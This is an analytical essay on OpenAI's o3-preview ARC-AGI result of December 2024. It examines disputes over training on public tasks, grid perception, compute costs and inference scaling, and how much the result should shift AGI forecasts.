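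Altman changed how certain he sounded about the method more than he changed his timetable. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". In November, in a remark quoted in the comments on *Scaling inference*, he said he could see a path on which progress would keep compounding for another three, six or nine years. In a January blog post, he said OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence, but he gave no date.

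Amodei's forecast barely changed. In an October 2024 essay, he had already described a "country of geniuses" that he thought could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. His January forecast was more confident but no earlier. In a 2023 interview with Patel (cited by a reader of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030*), he had said that a model might pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation within two or three years. That is a lower bar than a country of geniuses, but he put it the same length of time away.

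None of the three men cited ARC-AGI as a reason in his statement. The writer Gwern, commenting on *Scaling inference*, suggested that OpenAI's staff had become almost euphoric because they could see how quickly each model was helping to train the next. Every problem o1 solved could become a training example for o3. If so, outsiders had good reason to take the staff's confidence seriously, because it was based on private evidence.

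The companies also needed investors, and a founder who says AGI is close makes the company sound more valuable. Altman's January post came about two weeks before OpenAI announced the Stargate data-centre plan. Cotra thought some company employees had a record of predicting AGI too early, as one might expect from their incentives and the people around them. Greenblatt reports that when OpenAI released o1, its employees wrongly believed rivals had already made similar advances. Their inside knowledge of one laboratory evidently did not give them an accurate picture of the field.

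### Who chose to comment

Public comments are a poor guide to how many people changed their minds, because those who did have more to say. Suppose 1,000 people read about o3 and 100 of them changed their AGI forecast. If one in five of those 100 posted about it, and one in fifty of the other 900 posted that their forecast hadn't changed, there would be 20 posts reporting a change and 18 reporting none. More than half of the posts would report a change, although only a tenth of the readers had made one.

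The people commenting on o3 were an unusual group. *o3, Oh My* quotes Benjamin Todd's remark that most of the news sites he checked had not mentioned AI, and that his Twitter feed was a bubble. People who follow AI closely enough to comment on the Friday before Christmas may have expected more from o3 than the public did, and so had less reason to change their forecasts, but they may also have been quicker to get excited.

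Other pressures lead people to understate how much they changed their minds. Well-known critics lose some standing if they admit to a large change, so they might look more stubborn in public than they were. Forum readers gain some standing by claiming they saw the news coming, which might make them look more prescient than they were. Evidence of excitement can also disappear, as it did when Mays deleted his post.

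The participants in the 2023 dialogue are better evidence because they had given numerical forecasts before anyone knew about o3, and all of them were later asked for updates. Without that follow-up, Kokotajlo might never have reported that his forecast hadn't changed. But the updates covered more than a year, so they can't isolate the effect of the o3 announcement in December 2024. Nobody seems to have asked a fixed group of forecasters for an AGI date just before the announcement and again just after it.

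## The dispute over training on public tasks

Within days of the o3 announcement, people were arguing over the word "tuned", which ARC Prize had used to describe o3-preview on its graph of the scores. ARC Prize explained in a note that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, about 300 tasks, and had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had raised the score. Some critics thought OpenAI had trained on the test, while others thought it had used the tasks as intended.

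### What OpenAI did with the tasks

The argument mixed up four different things that OpenAI might have done.

| What OpenAI might have done | What the score would then mean | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answers to the test puzzles | Almost nothing | None |
| Trained on practice puzzles that have other rules | Ability plus some benefit from practice | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Fine-tuned a special version of o3 for ARC puzzles | The ability of a specialist, not of o3 in general | OpenAI denied it |
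| Mixed practice puzzles into o3's general training | The ability of a general model with some practice | OpenAI's own account |

A leak of the test answers is unlikely, because a model being tested receives only the demonstrations and the test input, not the answer. However, ARC Prize had sent the semi-private puzzles to OpenAI's servers when it tested earlier models, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge the risk this creates.

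The scores don't suggest that o3-preview had memorised the public evaluation tasks either. ARC Prize suspects overfitting when a system's public and semi-private scores differ by more than 10 points. The gap was 7 points for o3-preview's smaller run, 4 for its larger run, and 15 for the MIT and Cornell team's system.

ARC Prize added some confusion in its April 2025 analysis by stating that OpenAI had used 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would be 750 of the 1,000 tasks, including most of the public evaluation set. The wording was probably loose, since the December note and OpenAI's staff both referred to the public training set.

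Rhythm Garg of OpenAI responded to the suspicion that the company had used a special model for ARC in a reply quoted in *o3, Oh My*. He wrote that OpenAI had used one fully general model for all its o3 tests, that the ARC tasks were "a tiny fraction" of the model's training data, and that the company had not fine-tuned it for ARC afterward. Asked whether the team had been trying to improve at such puzzles, he said it hadn't been thinking about ARC at all. Sam Altman had been less clear at the launch, where he seemed to say both that OpenAI targeted the benchmark and that it had done no specific work on it.

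Garg had an interest in defending the result, but his account is specific and nothing public contradicts it. The best argument against it relies on OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that it had not directly trained the released o3 on ARC-AGI. One forum reader argued that o3-preview was therefore probably a special version, since a company can't easily remove something from a model once it has trained on it. That doesn't follow, because the released o3 is a different model and OpenAI may have trained it on a different mix of data.

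It is still unclear how OpenAI trained o3-preview on the 300 tasks. It may have included the tasks and their answers as ordinary training text, or used them in reinforcement learning, with the model attempting each puzzle many times. Some LessWrong readers favoured the second explanation because the 75–25 split resembles how developers often train on part of a set and keep the rest to check progress. If they are right, o3-preview probably learned more from each puzzle than it would have from the text alone.

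### The argument from novelty

Gary Marcus accepted that OpenAI had followed the test's rules. His complaint, set out by Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, was that viewers of the launch would have thought o3 took the test cold, as a person would. A LessWrong post, *ARC AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, develops the objection further. (Its author later withdrew the accusation of cheating but kept the argument.) It has three steps:

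1. ARC-AGI measures how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems.
2. Practice on ARC puzzles makes other ARC puzzles less unfamiliar.
3. So the score of a system that has practised overstates its ability to adapt.

Whether ARC-AGI measures adaptation in this sense depends on what must be unfamiliar to the solver. A solver who has practised still has to discover a new rule for each task, but the format and the kinds of rule recur. According to Chollet and colleagues, the public training set is meant to show solvers the format and teach them basic concepts, such as objects and counting. On that view, only the rule needs to be new. After the announcement, Chollet said that OpenAI had used the set as intended. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* gives a stricter reading of his 2019 paper, in which solvers should need little or no such practice.

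The test was also an imperfect measure of adaptation before anyone trained o3 on it. The organisers found that the entries to the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private tasks, almost entirely by brute-force search. They concluded that a large fraction of the tasks carried little information about progress towards AGI.

ARC Prize now accepts a version of the claim that practice makes the test less unfamiliar. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. The model still referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are ARC's colour codes. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) take this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. They describe a new kind of overfitting, in which a reasoning model does well on hidden tasks it has never seen because they are similar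 enough to public ones. They could not measure how much this helps or tell whether it was deliberate.

The organisers designed their next test differently as a result. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more private tasks than public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the public games only demonstrate the format and that the private games are deliberately unlike them. This supports the critics' general point, but Gemini 3 appeared almost a year after o3-preview and had probably seen far more ARC material than 300 puzzles.

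The score is therefore probably too high, but the argument doesn't establish whether the excess is two points or forty. Defenders of o3 had several replies.

One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that nearly every valuable human skill also takes practice or instruction, and another noted that the people who provided ARC's human scores could learn from one puzzle to the next. The post's author answered that o3's developers had arranged its training and o3 had not decided to practise. If a job requires countless skills as hard as ARC, the author argued, someone would have to arrange training for each of them. This is a good reason to deny that o3 was AGI, but it doesn't show how much the training helped. OpenAI had not claimed that o3 was AGI.

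Defenders also pointed out that earlier record holders had trained much more heavily. MindsAI, which had the best private score of 2024, trained its model on the public evaluation set and on synthetic puzzles, then trained it again on each private task's demonstrations. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes the method of the ARChitects, who won the top prize in 2024. They trained a model for 98 hours on a high-end graphics chip, using new examples of the 400 public training tasks, and then trained it further for each test task. Other teams could use a collection of 400,000 synthetic puzzles. As far as Chollet could tell, OpenAI had generated none. OpenAI did nothing unusual by the standards of the contest, but this defense doesn't help anyone compare o3 with GPT-4o.

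The simplicity of the prompt is a weaker reply. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, was impressed that OpenAI had simply told the model to find the common rule that turns inputs into outputs. Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI said he had written down a format that looked clean and used it. This rules out clever prompting as the explanation for the score, but not practice, because a model that has already worked through 300 puzzles needs few instructions.

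### Trained and untrained scores side by side

Most of the excitement came from comparing o3-preview with earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI reportedly had not trained those models on ARC puzzles, so the comparison combines the effects of a better model and some training for the test. o3-preview's lead looks much smaller when it is compared with systems built or trained for ARC.

| System | Preparation for ARC | Semi-private score | Lead of o3-preview (75.7%) |
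|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None reported | 5% | 71 points |
| o1, high setting | None reported | 32% to 35% | 41 to 44 points |
| MIT and Cornell team | Training on ARC puzzles and on each test task | 47.5% | 28 points |
| Berman | Hand-built search around an existing model | 53.6% | 22 points |

Marcus complained that graphs from both OpenAI and Chollet had left out the MIT result, which made the jump look bigger than it was. That is a fair criticism of the graphs. The smaller leads have their own problem, though, because the MIT system used a far smaller model than o3 and Berman's used an older one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of practice. For that, one would need to split the lead over o1 into two parts:

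lead = (o3 with practice − o3 without) + (o3 without practice − o1 without).

Only o3's score with the ARC training is known. Chollet publicly agreed that it would have been best to also test the model without that training. The LessWrong post raised the suspicion that OpenAI would have published such a score if it had been good. That suspicion would be stronger if OpenAI had fine-tuned a special version, because it could have tested the model from before the fine-tuning. If the puzzles were scattered through o3's general training, OpenAI might have had to repeat much of that training to get the score.

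A later comparison erred in the opposite direction. In April 2025 Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, wrote that the released o3's best reliable score, which he gave as 56%, was no better than the 61% the MIT laboratory had reported in November. But that 61% matches the MIT team's result on the easier public evaluation set. On the semi-private set, the MIT system scored 47.5% after extensive ARC training, while the released o3 scored 53% without any direct training. ARC Prize thinks the released model's training data probably included some ARC tasks from the internet. Even so, its score suggests that a general model could do well with much less preparation than specialized systems needed. The score doesn't show how o3-preview would have performed without training on ARC tasks, because OpenAI also changed the model and reduced the computation available to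 it.

### What practice adds to other models

The published experiment closest to OpenAI's account is by Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, on about 92,000 problems. These were mostly mathematics and programming but included ARC puzzles, with ARC-style puzzles making up at most about one in twenty. They compared the results with models that other groups had trained from the same starting point on narrower material.

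The larger model solved 7.6% of the ARC-AGI test puzzles, compared with 2.3% and 5.3% for its two rivals. The smaller one solved 3.3%, compared with 0% to 0.75% for its rivals. In a separate experiment, training on mathematics, programming or other subjects alone barely improved ARC scores. These results give the critics some support, since reinforcement learning helped these models with ARC mainly when it included similar puzzles. But training on such puzzles was far from enough, as even the models that had done so failed more than 90% of the test.

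In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) took a small model that its developers had already trained on more than 100,000 ARC puzzles, most of them synthetic, and trained it further on 1,920 real task records. Its average score on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 29.0% to 31.7%. This is a small gain, since repeated runs of the same system typically differ by about two points. Training on another 96,000 synthetic puzzles brought no further improvement.

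They also trained a larger reasoning model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions. Its score rose from 26.8% to 44.0%, but most of the gain came from changes to how the model produced its answers, such as writing a program after each answer and checking it on the demonstrations. More training therefore seems to add only a few points for a model that has already had some, though the first few hundred puzzles may well add more.

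Training can help small specialised models far more. According to Chollet and colleagues, no system that predicted answers directly from a fixed language model scored above 11% in 2024, while the best ones that trained on each task's demonstrations passed 40%. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman pioneered that method. Their paper *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reviews earlier attempts that used models without further training, including one in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored no more than 10.6%. But the systems that passed 40% changed the model for each puzzle, which OpenAI is not known to have done.

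The results give a very rough estimate of how o3-preview would have scored without practice. The estimate assumes that practice multiplies the odds of solving a puzzle by the same factor in every model. That factor is between 1.5 and 3.5 for the larger model in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, depending on the rival it is compared with, and about 1.1 for the small model of Nguyen and Trinh. o3-preview's score of 75.7% corresponds to odds of 3.1 to 1. Dividing those odds by these factors gives a score without practice of between 47% and 73%.

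The range is wide, and the assumption could easily be wrong because all these models are much weaker than o3. (The smallest models, which solved almost nothing without practice, would give a lower figure.) Still, even 47% would be well above o1's 32% to 35%. Practice could explain o3's whole lead over o1 only if 300 puzzles in a much larger training mixture added more than 40 points.

### Larger grids

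Mike Bober-Irizar objected that older models had failed many puzzles because they could not read large grids. His *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, written under the name anokas, sorted the public evaluation tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells. The limit for o3-preview was perhaps 4,096 cells. Most tasks have around 1,000 cells, which is between the two limits.

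The evidence that people have no such trouble comes from a study that gave each task to about ten online workers. o3-preview did better than the average worker on small tasks and worse on the largest.

The 80% drop that Bober-Irizar found with enlarged puzzles comes from 39 tasks that o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, had solved on the first try. He doubled every row and column, making each grid four times as large, and the model then solved only 8 of them. Chance can't explain much of this drop, because he had chosen the 39 by retesting 57 tasks that o1-mini had solved before. It solved 68% of the 57 again at normal size, but only 21% of the 39 once they were enlarged.

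The likely reason is that these models receive a grid as a line of text. Two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart, and an answer can take 1,800 tokens. In several of its failures, o3-preview clearly used the right approach but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. In earlier work, Bober-Irizar and his colleagues had let models read the grids column by column as well as row by row, which raised some models' scores by up to 100%.

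A problem like this can make gradual progress look sudden, because one wrong cell fails the whole task. If a model that knows the rule gets each cell wrong with probability e, independently of the others, its chance of getting all n cells of a grid right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a typical grid of 90 cells and to the same grid after doubling.

| Error rate per cell | 90 cells all correct | 360 cells all correct |
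|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | under 1% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 70% |

A model that cuts its error rate from 2% to 0.5% goes from solving 16% of typical grids to solving 64%, without getting any better at finding rules. A model with an error rate of 0.5% would lose about three quarters of its solutions when the grids double in size, which is close to what happened to o1-mini. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how small improvements in reading and copying could produce a jump like o3's.

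o3's reasoning may still have improved. Bober-Irizar could not test o3-preview on enlarged puzzles and found o1 too expensive, so his experiment covers only one small model. He also notes that one could reasonably expect an AGI to cope with larger grids. If his argument is right, though, GPT-4o and o1 reasoned better than their ARC scores suggested. In that case, part of the progress that seemed to arrive in December 2024 had happened earlier, and the low scores people had cited against language models were weaker evidence than they seemed.

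The two criticisms also overlap, because a model could learn to read and copy grids accurately, among other skills, from 300 practice puzzles. It would therefore be a mistake to discount the score for practice and then again in full for perception.

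## The dispute over compute cost

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so every published figure for its cost multiplies the number of tokens it produced by the price of some other model. By ARC Prize's current estimate, the run that scored 87.5% cost $4,560 per puzzle, about 900 times what ARC Prize had paid people to solve one. Sceptics concluded that OpenAI had achieved the score by using more computation, and that nobody could keep multiplying the amount used. Others expected the same performance to become cheap soon, and on ARC-AGI-1 it did. It was harder to settle whether reasoning models in general depend on ever-higher spending, and at least one prominent commentator changed his mind about this in 2026.

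### Three prices for the same tokens

On the 100 semi-private tasks, o3-preview produced 33.5 million tokens in the smaller run and 5.7 billion in the larger one. ARC Prize now prices them at $80 per million:

33.5 × $80 = $2,680, or about $27 per task

5,700 × $80 = $456,000, or $4,560 per task.

ARC Prize has changed the price twice, and the estimates changed with it.

| Price in use from | Price per million tokens | Smaller run, per task | Larger run, per task |
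|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600, as for o1-pro | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80, as for o3-pro | $27 | $4,560 |

The tenfold jump in March 2025 followed the launch of o1-pro, which cost $600 per million output tokens, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's o1-pro is the most expensive AI model in the industry*. OpenAI had still not priced o3. Mike Knoop said o1-pro seemed the closer comparison because of how much test-time compute o3-preview had used, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. ARC Prize also removed the larger run, which exceeded its $10,000 limit, from the leaderboard chart. That led to headlines such as Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which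 was on sale by then, and most of the increase disappeared.

The o1-pro price was probably a poor basis for estimating o3-preview's cost. OpenAI described o1-pro as using more computation than o1, so its high price presumably covers extra computation behind each billed token. The token count for o3-preview already seems to include all of its attempts, so applying the o1-pro rate may have counted some computation twice. Using the o3-pro price could cause the same error on a smaller scale. These are also retail prices, and OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower.

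ARC Prize's current table has an outdated cost of $66,772 for the smaller run on the public evaluation set. The run used 111 million tokens, so that figure matches the abandoned price of $600 per million. At $80 per million, the cost would be about $8,900. ARC Prize originally gave $6,677 for the run, and Simon Willison multiplied that by 172 to estimate roughly $1.15 million for the larger public run. By the published token counts, the larger run used only 86 times as many tokens, so at the same price per token it would have cost about half his estimate.

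### What 1,024 attempts add

OpenAI had ARC Prize set the number of samples separately from the model's reasoning effort. ARC Prize observed that when a system combines many attempts, accuracy goes up and efficiency goes "way down". The larger run took about 14 minutes per puzzle, and the smaller run took just over one minute. The larger run produced nearly 70,000 tokens a second, so many of its attempts must have run at the same time.

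Toby Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, calculated that each of the model's attempts at a puzzle ran to about 137 pages. Together, its attempts at each puzzle contained nearly as many words as the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

Voting helps when a model finds the right answer often enough but not reliably. Suppose it is right in 40% of attempts and its wrong answers are all different, as they may be when there are many ways to get a grid wrong. With six attempts, the right answer appears at least twice, and so wins the vote, 77% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it wins almost every time. If the model is right in only 10% of attempts, going from six attempts to 1,024 raises the chance of winning from 11% to almost 100%. But if one particular wrong answer turns up in 15% of attempts, the extra attempts make that answer more likely to win. More sampling therefore can't supply a rule the model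 never thinks of or correct a mistake it makes consistently.

This helps explain why the extra computation improved the score so little. Using 172 times as much, or between seven and eight doublings, raised the score by 11.8 percentage points. Each doubling added about 1.6 points, roughly half of what Greenblatt had gained per doubling with GPT-4o. Each additional puzzle solved cost about $38,000. Another 172-fold increase would have raised the cost to $780,000 per puzzle attempted, with only 12.5 points left to gain.

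Percentage points understate improvements near the top of a test. The larger run scored about 12 points higher than the smaller one, which cut the share of failures almost in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Still, the smaller run had already achieved most of the improvement over o1, at $27 a puzzle. The larger run's enormous cost is a reason to discount the last 12 points far more than the first 76.

### The price of a person

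ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per task. The smaller run of o3-preview cost about five times as much per task, and the larger one about 900 times as much. Chollet added that people use only a few cents' worth of energy on a task.

The $5 figure is what one organisation paid, and other people might work for less. Ord wrote that his ten-year-old could solve these puzzles in about four minutes each, and $5 for four minutes is $75 an hour. In an earlier essay he had used $3 for an untrained person. The choice matters little for the larger run, which cost hundreds of times more than either figure.

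Matching people on price is also a different standard from matching them on computation. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in *o3, Oh My*, thought a general system might have to be "pretty superhuman" to solve ARC puzzles for ten cents each, because a person's brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second and probably works for minutes on the harder puzzles. On her view, a machine could use a lot of computation on ARC without being less capable than a person.

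### Bought once, or soon affordable

In *o3, Oh My*, Mowshowitz attributed much of the progress from o1 to o3 to spending over $1,000 on a task, a trick he thought OpenAI could not repeat many more times. Few tasks justify a slow query that costs $10,000 or more, especially if the answer may be wrong. He expected the next jump of the same size to take longer unless o3 itself sped up research.

Seb Krier, also quoted there, said complaints about o3's cost ignored how quickly prices had fallen for every earlier model. Chollet had also predicted falling costs, and Mowshowitz agreed. Their argument is compatible with the complaints, because it is about the cost of repeating an old result, while the complaints are about the cost of the next one. A forecaster could expect o3's performance to cost a few dollars within a year or two and still doubt that another jump would follow in three months.

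Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) made a careful early case for caution. ARC Prize had plotted the o3 scores against cost on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. A straight line on such a chart means that the gain from each step costs ten times as much as the same gain from the step before, even though the line looks like steady progress. Running a model repeatedly and keeping the best answer produces similar lines, so the chart alone can't show that o3 did better than brute force.

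The chart also did not compare o3 fairly with o1. Even the smaller o3 run used more than ten times as much computation as o1 on its low setting, and the larger run used more than a thousand times as much. Ord estimated how long it would take to close the thousandfold cost gap between o3 and a person. Better algorithms had been reducing the computation needed by a factor of about three a year, and the price of computation had been falling by a factor of about 1.4 a year, for a combined factor of about four. At that rate, the gap would take about five years to close, since 4⁵ = 1,024. He concluded that o3 had shown early what would be affordable in 2030, and that treating it as three months of progress would lead people to overestimate later progress. His best guess was that AI would beat o3's score at human-level cost in less than six years.

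Prices on ARC-AGI-1 fell far faster than Ord's general rate, which implied a fourfold drop in a year. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the semi-private set for $11.64 per task. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* compares this with a score of 88% a year earlier, which cost roughly $4,500 per task. The price had fallen by a factor of nearly 400 and was now only about twice what ARC Prize had paid people per task.

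Part of this fall comes from the choice of starting point. Asking a model 1,024 times is a very wasteful way to gain 12 points, so any model that could do without it would look much cheaper. Measured from the smaller run, the improvement was from 76% for $27 to 90.5% for under $12, which is still fast progress but less spectacular. Later models had probably also seen more ARC puzzles in training. Even so, within a year it was no longer true that only a very rich company could afford a score of 87.5%.

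When ARC Prize raised its estimate of o3-preview's price in March 2025, Ord noted that it had gone up tenfold, although people had told him it would soon come down. On the revised chart, o3-preview was barely above the trend of the o1 models, and Ord judged that training on ARC tasks could easily explain the difference. But ARC Prize had changed only the price, not the amount of computation the model used, and the December restatement withdrew most of the increase that his revised judgement relied on. His January point that the two models were never tested at equal cost doesn't depend on the price and remains valid.

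The released o3 gives a rough indication of how much of o3-preview's gain over o1 depended on heavy computation. It scored 53% at medium effort and cost much less to run. By Ord's estimate, that score preserved about half of the gain. When ARC Prize compared medium and high effort on the same tasks, high effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers. Because the released o3 is a different model from o3-preview, the reduction in computation doesn't fully explain the loss of the other half.

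### How much came from thinking longer

By autumn 2025 the argument had shifted to reasoning models in general. Reinforcement learning can improve a model by making each step of its reasoning better, or by teaching it to make good use of a much longer chain of reasoning. The second kind of improvement is called inference scaling. The company pays for training once, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question.

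Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, separated the two using data from Epoch AI. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model it had been trained from. Let B be the older model's score with answers of length t₀, and R(t) the reasoning model's score with answers of length t. The total gain at the longer length t₁ is then

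R(t₁) − B = [R(t₀) − B] + [R(t₁) − R(t₀)].

The first bracket is the benefit of training with answer length held equal. Ord estimated it by extending the reasoning model's trend line back to t₀. The second bracket is the benefit of longer answers, which were up to 30 times as long on the first of the three tests below.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
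|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The result depends on a single pair of models from one company, and none of the tests resembles ARC-AGI. It is also hard to divide the credit between training and longer reasoning. Ord says the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so longer reasoning would have added little without the training. The division is useful for predicting bills, because longer reasoning costs more each time, but less useful for judging how much the models had improved.

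In January 2026, Wiblin used Ord's work to explain why people had become more cautious about AGI. He said that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. He argued that this gain would be a one-off, because companies could go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to go on to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary questions. He was not very confident in this reasoning, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped working.

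Ord thought that more reinforcement learning, the obvious alternative, was an inefficient use of compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more thinking raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is roughly half as steep, so matching the gain from more thinking would take 100², or 10,000, times more training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls this interesting but thin evidence. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis and plotted few data points, and better training methods can make the training line much steeper.

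Epoch AI's main objection was that high costs don't last. Companies train smaller models to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips improve. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell by a factor of about three in those eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. It warned that tests may exaggerate the trend, since small imitation models tend to do better on tests than in other work.

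### Cost as a share of human wages

The price of old abilities is falling, but the newest ones could still be getting more expensive. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, an essay Ord published in December 2025, examines this question using METR's measurements of programming tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Ord read from one of METR's charts how much it cost for a model to reach a given horizon, then divided that amount by the length of the horizon to get an hourly cost.

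At their most economical, o3 cost $40 per hour of human work replaced and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, cost 40 cents. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that METR's trend depended partly on unsustainable spending. He cautioned that he had few models to compare and that METR had estimated the OpenAI costs from the price of o1, so they may have been several times too high.

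In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt argues that the compute cost per task can rise either because a model spends more on the same task, relative to what a person would cost, or because it does a bigger task. If a model goes from 15-minute tasks to two-hour tasks and its cost per task rises from $0.90 to $7.20, it still costs 3% as much as an engineer paid $120 an hour. Greenblatt would call only a rise in that percentage inference scaling. He illustrated the argument with invented data and offered no measurements.

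In a later analysis, Redwood selected tasks that each model had completed near its 50% horizon, estimated the cost from the number of tokens and the model's price, and divided it by the cost of a person doing the same task. The typical ratio was about 3% and had not risen as models improved. According to the analysis, Ord's figures were much higher because a model's horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon itself, so his method divided the budget for a long task by the length of a shorter one. For example, when GPT-5 solved a task of one to two hours, the run typically cost $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10.

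The 3% figure leaves out failed attempts. If half of all attempts fail, each failure costs as much as a success, and checking the work is free, AI's cost per completed task is about 6% of a person's. But failures cost more than successes for some reasoning models, and checking the work costs money. Among tasks of the same length, successful runs may also be the cheaper ones. These problems affect the size of the ratio more than its trend, and the ratio would have to be too low by a large factor for AI to cost as much as a person on these tasks.

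In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) partly withdrew his January argument because of this finding. He no longer expected the cost of thinking time to hold back AI much over the next few years, though he noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark. He also inferred from the 3% figure that, for important work, a company could let a model think about 30 times longer and still pay no more than it would pay a person. Any gain from this would come only once, and would sometimes be small because longer thinking has diminishing returns.

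Redwood's finding doesn't make o3-preview's larger run look more economical. The cost rose from about five times a person's to about 900 times on puzzles of the same size, which is inference scaling by Greenblatt's definition. The METR results instead remove a reason to think that later progress also came from inference scaling.

Ord had said in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, that his argument mainly predicted a noticeable slowdown from 2027 onwards. He thought METR's horizons might keep rising until then because its tests don't penalise high spending. To check for this, the Redwood analysis counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of human wages. Even when the limit was 1/32 of human wages, horizons doubled about every three months, almost exactly as fast as with no limit.

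## How large a change in forecast the result could justify

Given what people knew in December 2024, the whole o3 announcement justified raising a 45% chance of AGI by a given year to between 50% and 62%. This is a rough judgement for a forecaster with no strong prior view of ARC-AGI. Someone who had expected AGI to be distant because language models could not handle abstraction had reason to raise their forecast much more. The ARC-AGI score justified only part of any change, because OpenAI announced several other strong results for the same model that day.

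### Three illustrations

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. In terms of odds, it is

P(near | score) / P(far | score) = [P(near) / P(far)] × [P(score | near) / P(score | far)].

Here "near" means AGI arrives by some chosen year, and "far" means it arrives later or never. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in the examples below are invented, because nobody can measure how often a score like o3's would occur in either case.

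If a forecaster raises the probability that AGI is near from 45% to 50%, the odds rise from 45/55, or 0.82, to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.82 = 1.22. This ratio would result if the forecaster thought, for example, that o3's score had a 50% chance of occurring if AGI is near and a 41% chance if it is far. A ratio of 3 would have raised the odds to 2.45 and the forecast from 45% to 71%.

The smaller change is about the same size as a one-year fall in the Metaculus median. In the copy of the page from 22 December 2024, forecasters put 25 percentage points of probability on the four and a half years before the median date, or between 5 and 6 points per year. People who moved their median by a year were therefore treating the news as weak evidence.

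**Illustration 2: two explanations for one score.** Suppose a score like o3's could come from a real ability to adapt, with a 30% chance if AGI is near and 10% if it is far. It could also come from practice and heavy compute, with a 20% chance either way. The first explanation alone would give a ratio of 3. With both, the ratio is

(30% + 20%) / (10% + 20%) = 1.67,

and the forecast rises from 45% to 58% instead of 71%. The forecaster doesn't have to believe that practice and compute did produce the score. It is enough that they could have, because this makes the score less surprising in a world where AGI is far off. If they had a 50% chance of producing it, the ratio would be 1.33 and the forecast would rise only to 52%.

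**Illustration 3: news that was partly priced in.** A forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance if ARC-AGI-1 falls and 25% if it does not, and thinks its fall 60% likely. Before the result, the forecast has to be

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 25% = 34%.

When the test is beaten, the forecast should rise by only 6 points, to 40%. The two scenarios are 15 points apart, but the forecaster had already partly expected this result. Someone who had given it only a 10% chance would have started at 26.5% and risen by 13.5 points to the same 40%. At 49%, the chance Manifold's traders had given of the grand prize being won, the rise would be almost 8 points.

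### Was abstraction the missing ability?

The likelihood ratio depends on how closely ARC-AGI is related to AGI. The best argument for a close relationship starts from Chollet's claim, in his o3 report for ARC Prize, that o3 could recombine what it knew in a way earlier language models could not. That ability is close to what people usually mean by abstraction, which is finding the general rule behind a few examples and applying it to a new case.

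Years of building larger models had barely improved ARC-AGI-1 scores, so the models evidently needed something other than more knowledge. If they lacked only abstraction, and o3 had it, then AGI was much closer than it had seemed.

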